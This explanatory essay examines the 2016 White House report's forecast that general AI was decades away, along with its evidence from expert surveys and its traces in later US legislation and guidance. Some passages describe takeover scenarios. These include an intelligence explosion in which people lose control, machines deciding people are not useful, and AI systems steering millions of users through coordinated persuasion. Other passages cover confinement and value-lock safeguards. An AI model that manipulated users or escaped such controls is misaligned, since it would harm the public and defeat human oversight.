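# The 2016 White House report's judgment that general AI was at least decades away

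## What did the 2016 White House report say about general AI?

In October 2016 the White House released the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of artificial intelligence (AI) and the policy questions it raised. The report's introduction states that "General AI will not be achieved for at least decades," where General AI means a machine that could match a person at every kind of thinking. The report presented this forecast as the consensus of private-sector experts, and the council's Committee on Technology, which reviewed the document, agreed with it. The committee also concluded that long-term worries about super-intelligent machines should have little effect on policy at the time.

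The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) coordinates science and technology policy across the US executive branch. In 2016 John Holdren chaired it as director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science. Holdren and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, signed the report's cover letter, dated 12 October 2016. A new Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence drafted the report. Its co-chairs were Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and Smith's deputy, and Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Terah Lyons, a policy adviser to Smith, was its executive secretary. Twenty departments and agencies had seats on the subcommittee, including the CIA and the National Security Agency. *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, a later set of slides by Garris, dates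 the drafting to between May and September 2016.

The report was written during an AI boom, which it dated from about 2010 and credited to larger data sets, better machine-learning methods and faster computers. Its main example was ImageNet, a contest in which programs have to recognise what a photograph shows. The lowest error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people. The council acknowledged that the pace had surprised AI experts, but judged that this kind of progress would not lead to General AI.

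### Narrow AI and General AI

The council wrote that narrow AI "addresses specific application areas" and gave image recognition, translation, self-driving vehicles and strategy games as examples. All the AI that worked in 2016 was narrow. The council defined general AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), as "a notional future AI system" whose "apparently intelligent behavior" is "at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks."

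Whether the forecast has failed depends on the report's definition of general AI, which concerns behaviour. The word "apparently" leaves open whether such a system would understand anything or be conscious. Garris's slides, however, describe narrow systems as performing "reflexive tasks with no understanding", which suggests that general AI would need understanding. A sceptic who accepted that requirement could deny that a machine was general AI even if it did everything a person can do.

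The definition also covers only cognitive tasks. On a strict reading, a machine that couldn't fold a shirt could meet it, although the report elsewhere lists a housecleaning robot among the milestones on the way to general AI. "Full range" is a demanding condition, because a single weakness would disqualify a system that beat people at everything else. The council's companion plan for research funding, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, sets a looser standard. Produced by NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research, it requires human flexibility in "a broad range of cognitive domains" and names six, including language, perception and creativity.

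The report's definition of General AI does not specify what it means by "a person". Most adults cannot read an X-ray or prove a theorem, but some people can. If the standard is a typical adult, a single system needs only ordinary competence in every area, whereas if the standard is the expert in each field, the system must match a range of expertise that no individual has ever had. A system could meet the first standard years before one meets the second, and the definition does not indicate which applies. It also does not mention speed or cost, so a system that matched people slowly and at enormous expense would count.

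### "At least decades" and "the next 20 years"

Holdren and Smith made a second forecast in the cover letter, where they called it "very unlikely" that machines would have "broadly-applicable intelligence comparable to or exceeding that of humans" within the next 20 years, or by October 2036.

The sentence in the main text is more categorical than the one in the letter. It has no word of likelihood, and it gives a minimum wait but no maximum. Read literally, "decades" means at least two, so the earliest date is October 2036, which is also when the letter's fixed period ends, though the authors may have had thirty or fifty years in mind. The letter leaves room for error. If General AI arrived in 2034, the main text would be false, but Holdren and Smith could reply that something they had thought very unlikely had happened. If it arrived in 2040, both statements would hold, provided the main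 text is read literally.

The letter also describes a slightly different machine. Broadly applicable intelligence can still have gaps, so a system might fit the letter's description some time before it covered the "full range" in the definition.

Neither statement includes a numerical probability. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's (ODNI) rules for intelligence analysts, defines "very unlikely" as a 5 to 20 percent chance. On that scale, Holdren and Smith were allowing for up to a 20 percent chance of human-level machines by 2036. But the rules apply only to intelligence analysts. Although ODNI had a seat on the subcommittee, nothing in the letter indicates that its signatories were using ODNI's scale, and in ordinary speech "very unlikely" can easily mean 2 percent.

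The word "consensus" also needs qualification. Footnote 14, attached to the decades statement, says that expert opinion on the arrival of AGI ranged "from 2030 to centuries from now". The year 2030 was only 14 years away, which is less than two decades and within the period for which the letter calls human-level machines very unlikely. Some of these experts therefore expected General AI sooner than the supposed consensus allowed. NITRD's companion plan is more exact. It acknowledges "no general consensus" and then reports that most AI researchers thought general AI was still decades away. Garris sat on the drafting groups for both documents. The plan's wording is the better summary because footnote 14 describes a majority view with wide disagreement around it.

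The report attributes this view to the "private-sector expert community," which seems to mean experts outside government, not only company researchers. Elsewhere, it uses "private-sector" for the universities and scholarly associations that co-hosted OSTP's public workshops.

### Why the council thought General AI was far off

The report's argument takes up a few sentences and two footnotes. It first states that a "broad chasm seems to separate" the Narrow AI of the day from General AI, which on its own comes close to restating the conclusion. The supporting evidence is that researchers had tried for many decades to reach General AI by expanding narrow systems and had made little headway.

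Footnote 12 attributes the failure to the variety of problems that make up narrow AI, which has no single underlying technique. Engineers solve each problem with a shared toolkit of methods and some algorithms specific to that problem. Because every application appeared to need its own methods, nobody could generalize one narrow solution to produce general intelligence. NITRD's plan gives the examples of IBM's Watson, which had beaten the best players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had beaten the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Either program would have needed substantial re-engineering to handle a wider range of problems.

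The explanation in footnote 12 is the technical core of the case, and it depends on a fact about the methods of 2016 that could change. It would no longer hold if one trained system came to handle translation, games and images together. The report comes close to this point two pages later, where its primer describes machine learning as "a more general approach to finding solutions for many different problems". The two passages are compatible, since in 2016 the training procedure was general while the typical trained model still did one job. But the primer implies that the chasm between narrow and general AI was smaller in methods than in finished products, and the report does not consider what would follow from that.

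Leading researchers also told officials that there were many deep unanswered questions and "no clear path toward General AI", though they were optimistic about continued progress. Their testimony makes a late date more plausible but doesn't establish a particular one. They pointed out that major advances in computer science had taken 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity. The council used this figure to argue for steady research funding, but it also bears on the forecast. At that rate, an idea not yet conceived in 2016 would mature in 2031 at the earliest, five years before the letter's date.

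The last reason is the field's record of overly optimistic predictions. Herbert Simon, one of its pioneers, predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay humans at chess within a decade. According to footnote 14, it took 40 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Early predictions about machine translation were also too optimistic, and the technology had become usable only in the few years before 2016. The authors concluded that when people see a machine master one task, they wrongly imagine that it has much broader abilities.

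The string of premature forecasts is a fair warning against early dates, but it is weaker support for a late one because it does not show how much longer the wait will be. Simon's prediction did come true, though it took four times as long as he expected. The ImageNet results came faster than experts expected, and the report described them one page before its forecast without counting them against it. Together, the report's reasons suggest that general AI was far off, but it had to rely on expert opinion to estimate how far.

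### What the council concluded for policy

After its forecast, the report described the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which a capable enough AI designs a better one, which designs a better one again, until machines are far more intelligent than people. In the pessimistic version, people lose control of their future or die out. The report also described a more hopeful view, which it attributed to many researchers, in which intelligent systems work as assistants and teammates.

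The Committee on Technology then judged that long-term worries about "super-intelligent General AI" should have "little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the government should do almost the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified.

The report's estimate of "at least decades" applies to machines at least as capable as a person, but its policy conclusion is about machines far more capable than people, for which the report gives no date. The conclusion does not address a General AI that only matches human intelligence, which would already matter for employment and security.

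The committee qualified this conclusion, writing that prudence called for "some attention" to the possibility of harmful superintelligence, as long as this was not the main driver of AI policy. It also favoured investment in research on longer-term capabilities and on ways to manage them. In footnote 15, the committee doubted that an intelligence explosion was likely, "or even possible", and suggested that machine intelligence might instead keep rising gradually after passing the human level.

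The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, sent comments to OSTP's public consultation. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* called the resulting report "very promising" and singled out its support for long-term research.

### Obama's remarks to Wired

President Barack Obama gave a looser version of the same view in an interview with *Wired*. According to Futurism's *Obama*, he spoke with Joi Ito of the MIT Media Lab and the magazine's editor, Scott Dadich, in August 2016, while the subcommittee was still drafting the report. MIT News dates the interview's online publication to 12 October, which is also the date of the report's cover letter.

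Obama first described the "generalized A.I." of science fiction, in which computers become smarter than people and decide that people are not much use. "We're still a reasonably long way away from that," he said, as quoted by the news site Inverse, adding that his impression came from conversations with his top science advisers. He also saw some sense in watching for benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching. In a passage that MIRI reprinted, he said that if it came "over the course of three decades, five decades, whatever the latest estimates are", later generations would see it coming and work out what to do. He added "if ever" because some people argued that the problem was harder than it looked.

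Three decades from 2016 is 2046, ten years beyond the period in the cover letter. The figure deserves little weight as a separate estimate. Holdren ran the office that advised the president on science, so Obama was probably repeating what the report's own leaders had told him, and his phrase "whatever the latest estimates are" suggests he wasn't vouching for the number. He was firmer about what officials should do in the meantime. According to Futurism, he told his national security team not to "worry as much yet about machines taking over the world", but to worry about hostile actors breaking into computer systems.

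## What evidence did the report have that general AI was decades away?

The National Science and Technology Council had good evidence that most AI researchers did not expect General AI soon, but little evidence that it was very unlikely before 2036. The council claimed a consensus among experts, but its footnote to that claim names none of them. Officials had heard from researchers at five public workshops and had received 161 responses to a public consultation. Later in the report, the council also cited one survey of experts, whose answers imply a chance of roughly 30 to 40 percent by 2036, though for a somewhat easier target than General AI.

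### The workshops and the consultation

OSTP co-hosted the workshops between 24 May and 7 July 2016 in Seattle, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh, New York and Washington, D.C., and more than 2,000 people attended. Only the Pittsburgh meeting, held with Carnegie Mellon University, was mainly about the safety and control of AI. The others covered law, social good, emerging uses and economic effects. The council did not mention any vote or poll on when General AI would arrive.

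It did report how researchers thought officials could tell that General AI was getting close. Some said single systems would take on broader and less structured tasks. Others said one method would replace several specialized ones, or that particular technical problems would be solved. The problem they named most often was transfer learning, in which a program applies what it has learned on one task to new ones. A researcher might have expected some of these developments to take longer than others. The answers are consistent with a belief that General AI was far off, but they don't include a minimum number of years.

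The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) opened its consultation in June. Responses were voluntary, and OSTP would not consider any over 2,000 words. The topics ranged from law and jobs to research gaps and data sets. OSTP did not ask when general AI would arrive, so respondents who discussed timing did so unprompted. Felten and Lyons (2016) released the responses on 6 September, five weeks before the report.

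Anyone could respond to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), so the responses can provide arguments but can't measure how common a view is among experts. Universities and companies responded, as did a truck driver worried about automation and somebody who signed as Master Yoda of the Jedi Order. The 161 published responses also include duplicates, such as two entries with the same text from X, a research lab owned by Google's parent company.

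The council wrote that the consensus among commenters in the consultation was against broad regulation of AI research, and it cited a post by Felten and Lyons. But it cited neither the responses nor the workshops for its forecast about General AI.

### What respondents said about timing

The most authoritative sceptics were two professional bodies. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which called itself the world's largest AI society, told OSTP that most AI researchers were sceptical about the prospects of superintelligence. It complained that successes such as AlphaGo's had led people to believe, wrongly, that machines had general, human-level intelligence. The officers of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM)'s AI interest group came closest to the council's wording. They said most experts agreed that AI worked well only in specialised domains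 and that superintelligence was "decades away and might never be realized".

Both statements are about superhuman machines, whereas the council's forecast is about machines that match a person. Someone could be doubtful about superhuman machines and still expect human-level ones fairly soon. Neither body offered a poll of its members. AAAI's president and a committee wrote its response, and the ACM group's officers and advisers wrote theirs.

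DeepMind's response bears more directly on human-level AI. The company expected it would be "several decades" before AI could begin to account for the social and cultural context that people use in making judgments. A machine that matched people across the full range of cognitive tasks would have to do this too. The estimate is striking because it came from a company whose stated mission was to "solve intelligence" and whose program had just beaten Lee Sedol. But DeepMind gave no evidence for the figure, and offered it while arguing that people should see AI as a tool for experts rather than a replacement for them.

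The American Action Forum, a think tank, also said human-like AI was far beyond the technology of the time, and doubted that it would ever arrive. It was arguing for light regulation, and AAAI was arguing that fear should not curtail research, so these respondents were not neutral forecasters, though they may well have been sincere.

The groups that asked for work on long-term safety had their own interests, but their dates were not very different. Andrew Critch, writing for MIRI, cited surveys with median estimates between 2040 and 2050 for fully automated superhuman intelligence. He called such dates highly uncertain and wanted research to begin early because new fields take a long time to build. The Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's group at Oxford, thought human-level AI "might be possible in the decades to come". It asked the government to fund safety research but said regulating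 AI because of these long-term concerns would be "extremely premature".

GoodAI, a company trying to build general AI, broadly agreed with the council about the size of the gap between narrow and general AI. It acknowledged that general AI had advanced less than narrow AI, and proposed to teach its system small skills gradually so that people could predict and control it better.

These respondents disagreed more about what to do than about when General AI would arrive. A researcher whose best guess was 2045 could agree that it was decades away. But General AI could easily arrive earlier than a best guess, and these responses gave the council no reason to rule that out.

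Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison raised a concern that applies even if General AI is decades away. He expected AI systems to hold constant, intimate conversations with their users and to learn how to influence them. Such systems could sway large economic and political decisions by coordinating subtle persuasion across hundreds of millions of people. They could do this without matching a person at every cognitive task. Hibbard wanted the law to require transparency about the purpose and methods of all advanced AI.

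### The survey by Müller and Bostrom

The council described only one survey of expert opinion, which two philosophers conducted in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), by which they meant a machine able to do most of the jobs people do, and no worse than an ordinary person would. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of HLMI, assuming that no major disruption held science back. They could also answer "never".

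The questionnaire went to 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied. One group had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where participants often criticized large claims about AI. Another had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, whose participants were committed to pursuing it. The other two groups were the members of the Greek AI association and the 100 most-cited living authors in the field. The table's last column gives an estimate, not found in the paper, of the chance of HLMI by 2036, when the cover letter's 20-year period ends.

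| Group | Replies | Median year, 10% chance | Median year, 50% chance | Median year, 90% chance | Implied chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 31% |
| Artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 41% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 31% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 28% |
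| All respondents | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 41% |

The council wrote that 80 percent of the survey's respondents believed human-level General AI would eventually arrive, and that half thought it at least 50 percent likely by 2040. The second figure matches the overall median, except that Müller and Bostrom calculated the median without the 4.1 percent who answered "never" when asked by what year the likelihood would reach 50 percent.

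The 80 percent figure does not appear in the paper. It most likely comes from the question about when respondents would be 90 percent confident that HLMI existed, to which 83.5 percent gave a year and 16.5 percent answered "never". But someone who answered "never" may still have thought HLMI more likely than not. When the question was about 50 percent confidence, about 96 percent gave a year. The council's figure therefore understates how many respondents thought HLMI would probably arrive one day.

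The council also left out the survey's result on danger. Respondents gave, on average, a 31 percent chance that HLMI's long-run effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad. Among the most-cited authors, the average was 21 percent. These estimates are relevant to the council's conclusion that long-term worries should have little effect on policy, though they don't show when General AI would arrive.

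### What the survey implies for 2036

For every group, 2036 falls between the 10 percent and 50 percent dates, so a straight line between those dates gives a rough estimate of the chance by 2036. For all respondents, the chance rises 40 percentage points over the 18 years from 2022 to 2040, or about 2.2 points a year. Adding 14 years of that rise to the initial 10 percent gives 41 percent in 2036. For the most-cited authors, the same 40-point rise takes 26 years, from 2024 to 2050, which gives 28 percent in 2036.

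On the intelligence analysts' scale, the cover letter's "very unlikely" would mean 5 to 20 percent. Both estimates are higher and fall in the next band, "unlikely", which runs from 20 to 45 percent. They stay in that band if a bell curve through the same two dates replaces the straight line, at 39 percent for all respondents and 25 percent for the most-cited authors.

A more serious weakness in the data is that each date is the median of a separate set of answers. The person in the middle at 10 percent may not be the person in the middle at 50 percent, so a line between the two dates may not match any respondent's answers.

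The sample also leans towards people who took the subject seriously. Attendees at the conferences on artificial general intelligence supplied 42 percent of the replies, and their answers make the overall date earlier. The most-cited authors are a better guide to the field, but only 29 of them answered. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. Those answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but three are too few to settle the matter. They also warned that they were measuring opinion, not producing well-founded predictions.

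The council's best defence is the definition of HLMI. A machine could carry out most professions as well as a typical worker and still fall short of a person in many kinds of thinking. Respondents would presumably have given lower odds for General AI, which has to cover the full range, and this could bring the most-cited authors' 28 percent below 20. The defence is weaker for the cover letter, because "broadly-applicable intelligence" is closer to HLMI than the main text's definition is.

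The council did not mention an older poll in the same paper that supports its judgment more strongly. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 123 participants estimated when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Only 7 percent chose a date within 25 years, or by 2031. Forty-one percent said it would take more than 50 years, and another 41 percent said it would never happen. The target was at least as hard as General AI, and many of the participants were prominent researchers.

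### The record of past forecasts

In footnote 45, the National Science and Technology Council cited two reviews of how well people predict technology. Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had examined 95 predictions of AI's arrival made between 1950 and 2012. By the council's account, most of the predictions put General AI within 20 years of being made. People had been predicting this for six decades, and the early predictions had been wrong.

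Like Simon's prediction about chess, this record gives reason to doubt early dates. It also gives reason to doubt the survey. Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that AI predictions tend to fall about 25 years ahead, whenever people make them, and the overall median in their survey was 27 or 28 years ahead. A sceptic could therefore set the survey aside, but that would leave the council with no numerical estimate, only the fact that General AI had not yet arrived.

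That fact alone doesn't make general AI very unlikely within 20 years. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen for the first time, based on how long people have been trying. After 60 years of AI research without success, it gives a 25 percent chance of success in the next 20. The rule ignores everything known about the difficulty of the problem, so the figure is only a starting point. The council needed its technical argument that narrow methods do not generalise to justify an estimate well below 25 percent.

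The other review was by Carrie Mullins of the Tauri Group, an analysis firm. She compared 50 years of technology forecasts with what happened. According to the council's summary, forecasts that looked more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin-flips. The council cited this as a reason to expect that monitoring AI would be difficult, but did not apply the warning to its own forecast, which looked at least 20 years ahead.

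A defender could reply that it is easier to predict that a technology will not arrive than to say when it will. Anyone who had said "not in the next 20 years" in any year from 1956 to 1996 would have been right. But the same person would have kept saying it until it was wrong, and their past success would not have helped them predict when that would happen. Mullins's result means that a forecast that far ahead should leave a good deal of room for error, which the main text does not. It doesn't mean that General AI had a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2036.

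### Other polls and studies from 2016

The council also cited *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a September 2016 report from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. A Stanford-based panel of AI researchers and other specialists wrote it. The panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, and thought machines with long-term goals and intentions of their own were unlikely in the near future. These findings agree with the council's general outlook, but the panel was studying life in a typical North American city up to 2030 and did not estimate when General AI would arrive.

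In the same month, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, published a poll in an article called *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity*. He had asked 193 AAAI fellows, a group of senior researchers, when superintelligence would arrive, and 80 had replied. None chose the next 10 years and 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years. 67.5 percent said more than 25 years and 25 percent said never, so more than nine in ten did not expect superintelligence by 2041.

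Etzioni's survey is weaker support for the council than it looks. He asked about machines much smarter than the best human minds, and he asked each fellow for a single answer, so somebody who saw a 30 percent chance by 2036 would still have chosen "more than 25 years". Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a related point in their reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, that a late best guess was compatible with serious concern. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years", and he was among the best-known researchers calling for work on the danger.

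The largest survey of the period came too late for the council to use. Katja Grace, John Salvatier, Allan Dafoe and colleagues questioned researchers in 2016 and published the results the next year as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They invited everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 people, about one in five, replied. The survey used a much stricter definition of HLMI, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance by 2025 and a 50 percent chance by 2061. A straight line between those two points gives about a 22 percent chance by 2036.

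This target is harder than General AI, because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Müller and Bostrom's target is easier than General AI. If respondents had been consistent, their odds for General AI by 2036 would have fallen between the results for the harder target, about 22 percent, and the easier one, 28 to 41 percent. But they were not consistent. When Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about the full automation of all jobs, a closely related outcome, they gave it a 10 percent chance by 2036 and a 50 percent chance by 2138. With that wording, "very unlikely" describes expert opinion well.

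The polls therefore support the council's belief that most experts expected a long wait for general AI. Experts put the chance of an early arrival at between about 10 and about 40 percent, depending on whom the pollsters asked and how they worded the question. The cover letter's phrase fits the lower part of that range.

### How MIRI received the report

MIRI reprinted the passage containing the forecast in its favourable post on the report and did not object to it. It welcomed the council's discussion of the open problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere. It also noted that the council had cited the review of 95 predictions, which MIRI counted as one of its own papers. The council's main evidence against early dates thus came partly from an organisation that wanted the government to prepare for General AI. Critch's submission had cited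 medians of 2040 to 2050, so MIRI could accept "decades" as a rough estimate and still argue that the research should start at once.

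## How did the judgment affect US policy?

Some of the 2016 report's wording reached US law, but the effect of its forecast is much harder to show. In December 2017 three senators copied the report's definitions of narrow and general AI into a bill. The bill never became law, but the next year Congress put most of the bill's definition of AI into a defence act, leaving out the clause on general AI. In 2020 the White House budget office told agencies to concentrate on narrow AI, a priority the council had expressed in different words. The forecast may also have made officials less inclined to prepare for general AI. This is plausible but unproven, because the policies they chose had plenty of other support.

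### The "same policies" argument

The National Science and Technology Council had a second reason for giving superintelligence little weight in policy. It argued that the right policies for the near to medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified. In its view, the best way to prepare for speculative dangers was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and to fund longer-term research.

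People who expect a catastrophe and people who don't can both want AI systems that behave predictably and resist hackers. The argument that the same policies suit both groups doesn't mention a date, but it depends on when general AI will arrive. If general AI is decades away, measures that only make sense for general AI can wait until after the "near-to-medium term", whose length the council did not specify. If it might arrive within ten years, some of those measures belong in near-term policy, and the same policies no longer suit both groups.

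### What the report asked for

Four of the report's recommendations bear on general AI. In Recommendation 10, the council told its subcommittee on AI to follow developments and report regularly to senior officials, especially on milestones. The subcommittee was to update "the list of milestones" as expert opinion changed. But in the passage before the recommendation, the council described only three broad types of milestone, with a few examples, and did not say which of them should lead to a change in policy. The subcommittee only had to "consider" reporting to the public, so it could comply without publishing a list.

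Recommendation 11 was for the government to monitor AI in other countries. Recommendation 12 asked industry to keep the government informed, including about whether milestones were likely to be reached soon, but companies had no legal duty to do so. Commercial laboratories regularly published their findings in 2016, but the council warned that competition might make them more secretive and progress harder to follow. It also suggested repeated surveys of experts, prediction markets, and analysis of trends in patents and publications.

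Monitoring of this kind is a sensible safeguard against a mistaken forecast, but only if somebody acts on the results, and the council did not specify who would.

Recommendation 13 was to prioritize basic and long-term AI research. The federal government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015 and, by a preliminary estimate, $1.2 billion in 2016. The council argued for more spending mainly on economic grounds. A company that pays for basic research bears the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit, so companies do too little of it. Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, told one of the workshops that his biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough of [it]". These arguments don't depend on when general AI will arrive, so growth in federal research spending would not be evidence that the forecast had influenced anyone.

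The council handed the question of jobs to another White House group, which was to publish its own study by the end of 2016. This work did not have to wait for general AI either, because automation could widen the gap between low-paid and well-paid workers long before a machine matched people at everything.

### General AI in the companion research plan

NITRD's task force used much the same forecast to argue for more attention to general AI. In the council's companion research plan, it made general-purpose AI one of the subjects for long-term federal investment. The task force reasoned that reaching general AI would take a long, sustained effort because most researchers thought it was decades away. It also thought the field might be entering a "third wave", in which systems would explain their results and generalize across broader types of task.

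The plan is more specific than the report about long-term safety. The task force wrote that AI systems might eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", meaning that the software would make substantial changes to itself. It called for research on four safeguards:

- ways for a system to check that its behaviour still fits its designers' original goals
- methods of confining a system while people evaluate it
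- techniques for learning what users value
- value frameworks that a system provably cannot alter when it modifies itself

These precautions address the kind of machine that the Committee on Technology said should have little impact on current policy. The two documents are consistent, since the committee had supported research on longer-term risks. But the plan set no budget for this work and no research agenda for any agency, so an agency could follow the plan without spending anything on the work.

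### The wording that Congress copied

Maria Cantwell, Todd Young and Ed Markey sponsored the Senate's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017*. Its definition of narrow AI shares sixteen consecutive words with the council's, including four examples. For AGI, the senators kept the "notional future" system whose "apparently intelligent behavior" is at least as advanced as a person's, but replaced "the full range of cognitive tasks" with "the range of cognitive, emotional, and social behaviors". Adding emotional and social behaviors makes the definition harder to meet, though dropping "full" may make it slightly easier.

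The two texts overlap too much to have been drafted independently. The senators' staff must have copied from the report or from a source the report also used, and the council cited no source for either definition.

The overlap in the bill's general definition of AI is weaker evidence, because the council took its taxonomy from a textbook that the senators could also have used. The textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, divides AI into systems that think like humans, act like humans, think rationally or act rationally. However, the senators' examples also follow the council's closely.

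Read literally, the definition of AGI could never have applied to anything if it had become law. Once somebody built such a system, it would no longer be notional or in the future.

The bill would have created a committee of 19 voting members to advise the commerce secretary on general and narrow AI. The committee could have revised the definitions. Its subjects included investment, jobs, bias, privacy and legal responsibility, but not when AGI might arrive or how to control it. The senators' priorities were thus close to the council's, but legislators interested in jobs and competitiveness could have chosen them without a forecast.

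For a few months, the bill's definition was the closest Congress had to an official one. In April 2018 the Congressional Research Service (2018), which advises Congress, reported that the government had no official definition of AI. It pointed to the Senate bill and its House companion. A later edition of the report pointed instead to section 238 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019, which became law in August 2018. Subsection (g) defines AI in five parts, most of them similar to parts of the bill's definition.

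| Element of the definition | 2016 report | 2017 bill | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI | "Notional future" system that matches a person at cognitive tasks | Nearly the same words, plus emotional and social behaviour | Absent |
| Narrow AI | Specific application areas, with four examples | Same words and examples | Absent |
| Systems that think like humans | Cognitive architectures, neural networks | Same | Same examples, in one clause with systems that act like humans |
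| Systems that act like humans | Turing test, language processing, reasoning, learning | Same, plus comparable tests | Kept, without the Turing test |
| Systems that think rationally | Logic solvers, inference, optimization | Absent | Absent |
| Systems that act rationally | Software agents and robots that achieve goals | Same | Same |
| Techniques that approximate a cognitive task | Absent | Added | Kept |
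| Systems that learn from experience or work without much oversight | Absent | Added | Kept |

Congress thus dropped the part of the bill most closely tied to the council's judgment, possibly because section 238 deals with AI that the Defense Department would develop and use, and defining a notional machine had little purpose there. The law would still cover general AI, because a machine that matched people at every cognitive task would meet several of the five descriptions. However, the statute did not treat general AI as a separate subject.

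Section 238 was still in place in 2026, when a North Carolina congressman proposed changes to other parts of it in the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*.

### The budget office's guidance on regulation

In February 2019, President Trump ordered the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to advise agencies on regulating AI outside government. Russell Vought, then OMB's acting director, issued a draft, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, in January 2020. The draft covered "narrow" or "weak" AI and excluded "more theoretical applications" of "strong" or "general" AI.

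Vought's draft excluded AI that might be sentient or conscious, AI that could work across many domains at a human level or better, and AI that could improve its own general abilities to a human level or beyond. Only the second resembles the council's definition, which concerned behaviour and left out consciousness. Vought did not copy the council's wording here, but he shared its view that general AI was too remote to shape current rules.

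Vought removed the sentence excluding strong or general AI from the final version, memorandum M-21-06 of November 2020, and gave no reason. The guidance still "focuses on" narrow AI, which it describes as performing "domain-specific or specialized tasks". Agencies could no longer cite an explicit exclusion, but the guidance gave them no advice about general AI.

The draft's two categories also excluded programs that could handle many kinds of task, but less well than a person. Such programs were too broad to be narrow AI and too weak to be general AI. The general-purpose chatbots that companies released a few years later fit that description.

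Some of the council's language did reach the memorandum through section 238(g), which Vought quoted in a footnote, so the phrase "cognitive architectures and neural networks" appeared in federal guidance four years after the council used it.

The forecast probably does not explain the memorandum's light approach to regulation. Vought told agencies not to hold AI to an "impossibly high standard" and to avoid rules that needlessly hampered innovation. His reasons were the benefits of AI and American economic leadership, so an official who expected general AI in 2035 could have written much the same guidance. The council also reported that commenters in the 2016 consultation had mostly opposed broad regulation of AI research, whatever they thought about when general AI would arrive.

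The memorandum also gives a practical example of the "same policies" argument. In an appendix, Vought warned that an AI system might pursue its defined goals in ways people had not intended, which is a mild form of the central fear about superintelligence. He advised agencies to manage this risk by adapting existing risk assessment methods and, for more dangerous applications, to consider what controls would be available if the system failed.

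### Do the right policies depend on timing?

The best recent support for the council's argument comes from RAND, a policy research organisation. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Gopal Sarma, Sunny Bhatt and colleagues list investments they consider worthwhile whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through some unfamiliar technology. The investments for government are technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track their capabilities, and forums for international coordination. The list overlaps with the council's recommendations on monitoring and hiring. This part of the analysis relies on reasoning and presents no new evidence. Language models did most of the drafting, under the researchers' direction.

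The main objection comes from the same chapter, where Sarma and colleagues identify other policies that depend on when powerful AI arrives. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense only if it will come soon, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it will come late. On security, they advise governments to plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability would be much worse than building the means to test for it too early.

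Jobs are a harder case. Governments can normally wait for signs of lost work or falling wages before they respond, but better unemployment insurance and retraining take years to legislate and organise. A government that waited for mass unemployment would be too late to protect people during the worst of it.

Policies could differ more if general AI seemed close. Outside testing of powerful models would be useful on almost any timeline, but a government that expected general AI soon might also make companies wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That wait would have had no purpose in 2016, when no AI system could do much to build its successor.

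A defender of the council can fairly argue that its argument covered only the near to medium term, which may have ended by 2026. On that reading, the argument was sound when the council made it but no longer applies. However, the council set no date for reviewing the argument and relied on monitoring to show when circumstances had changed.

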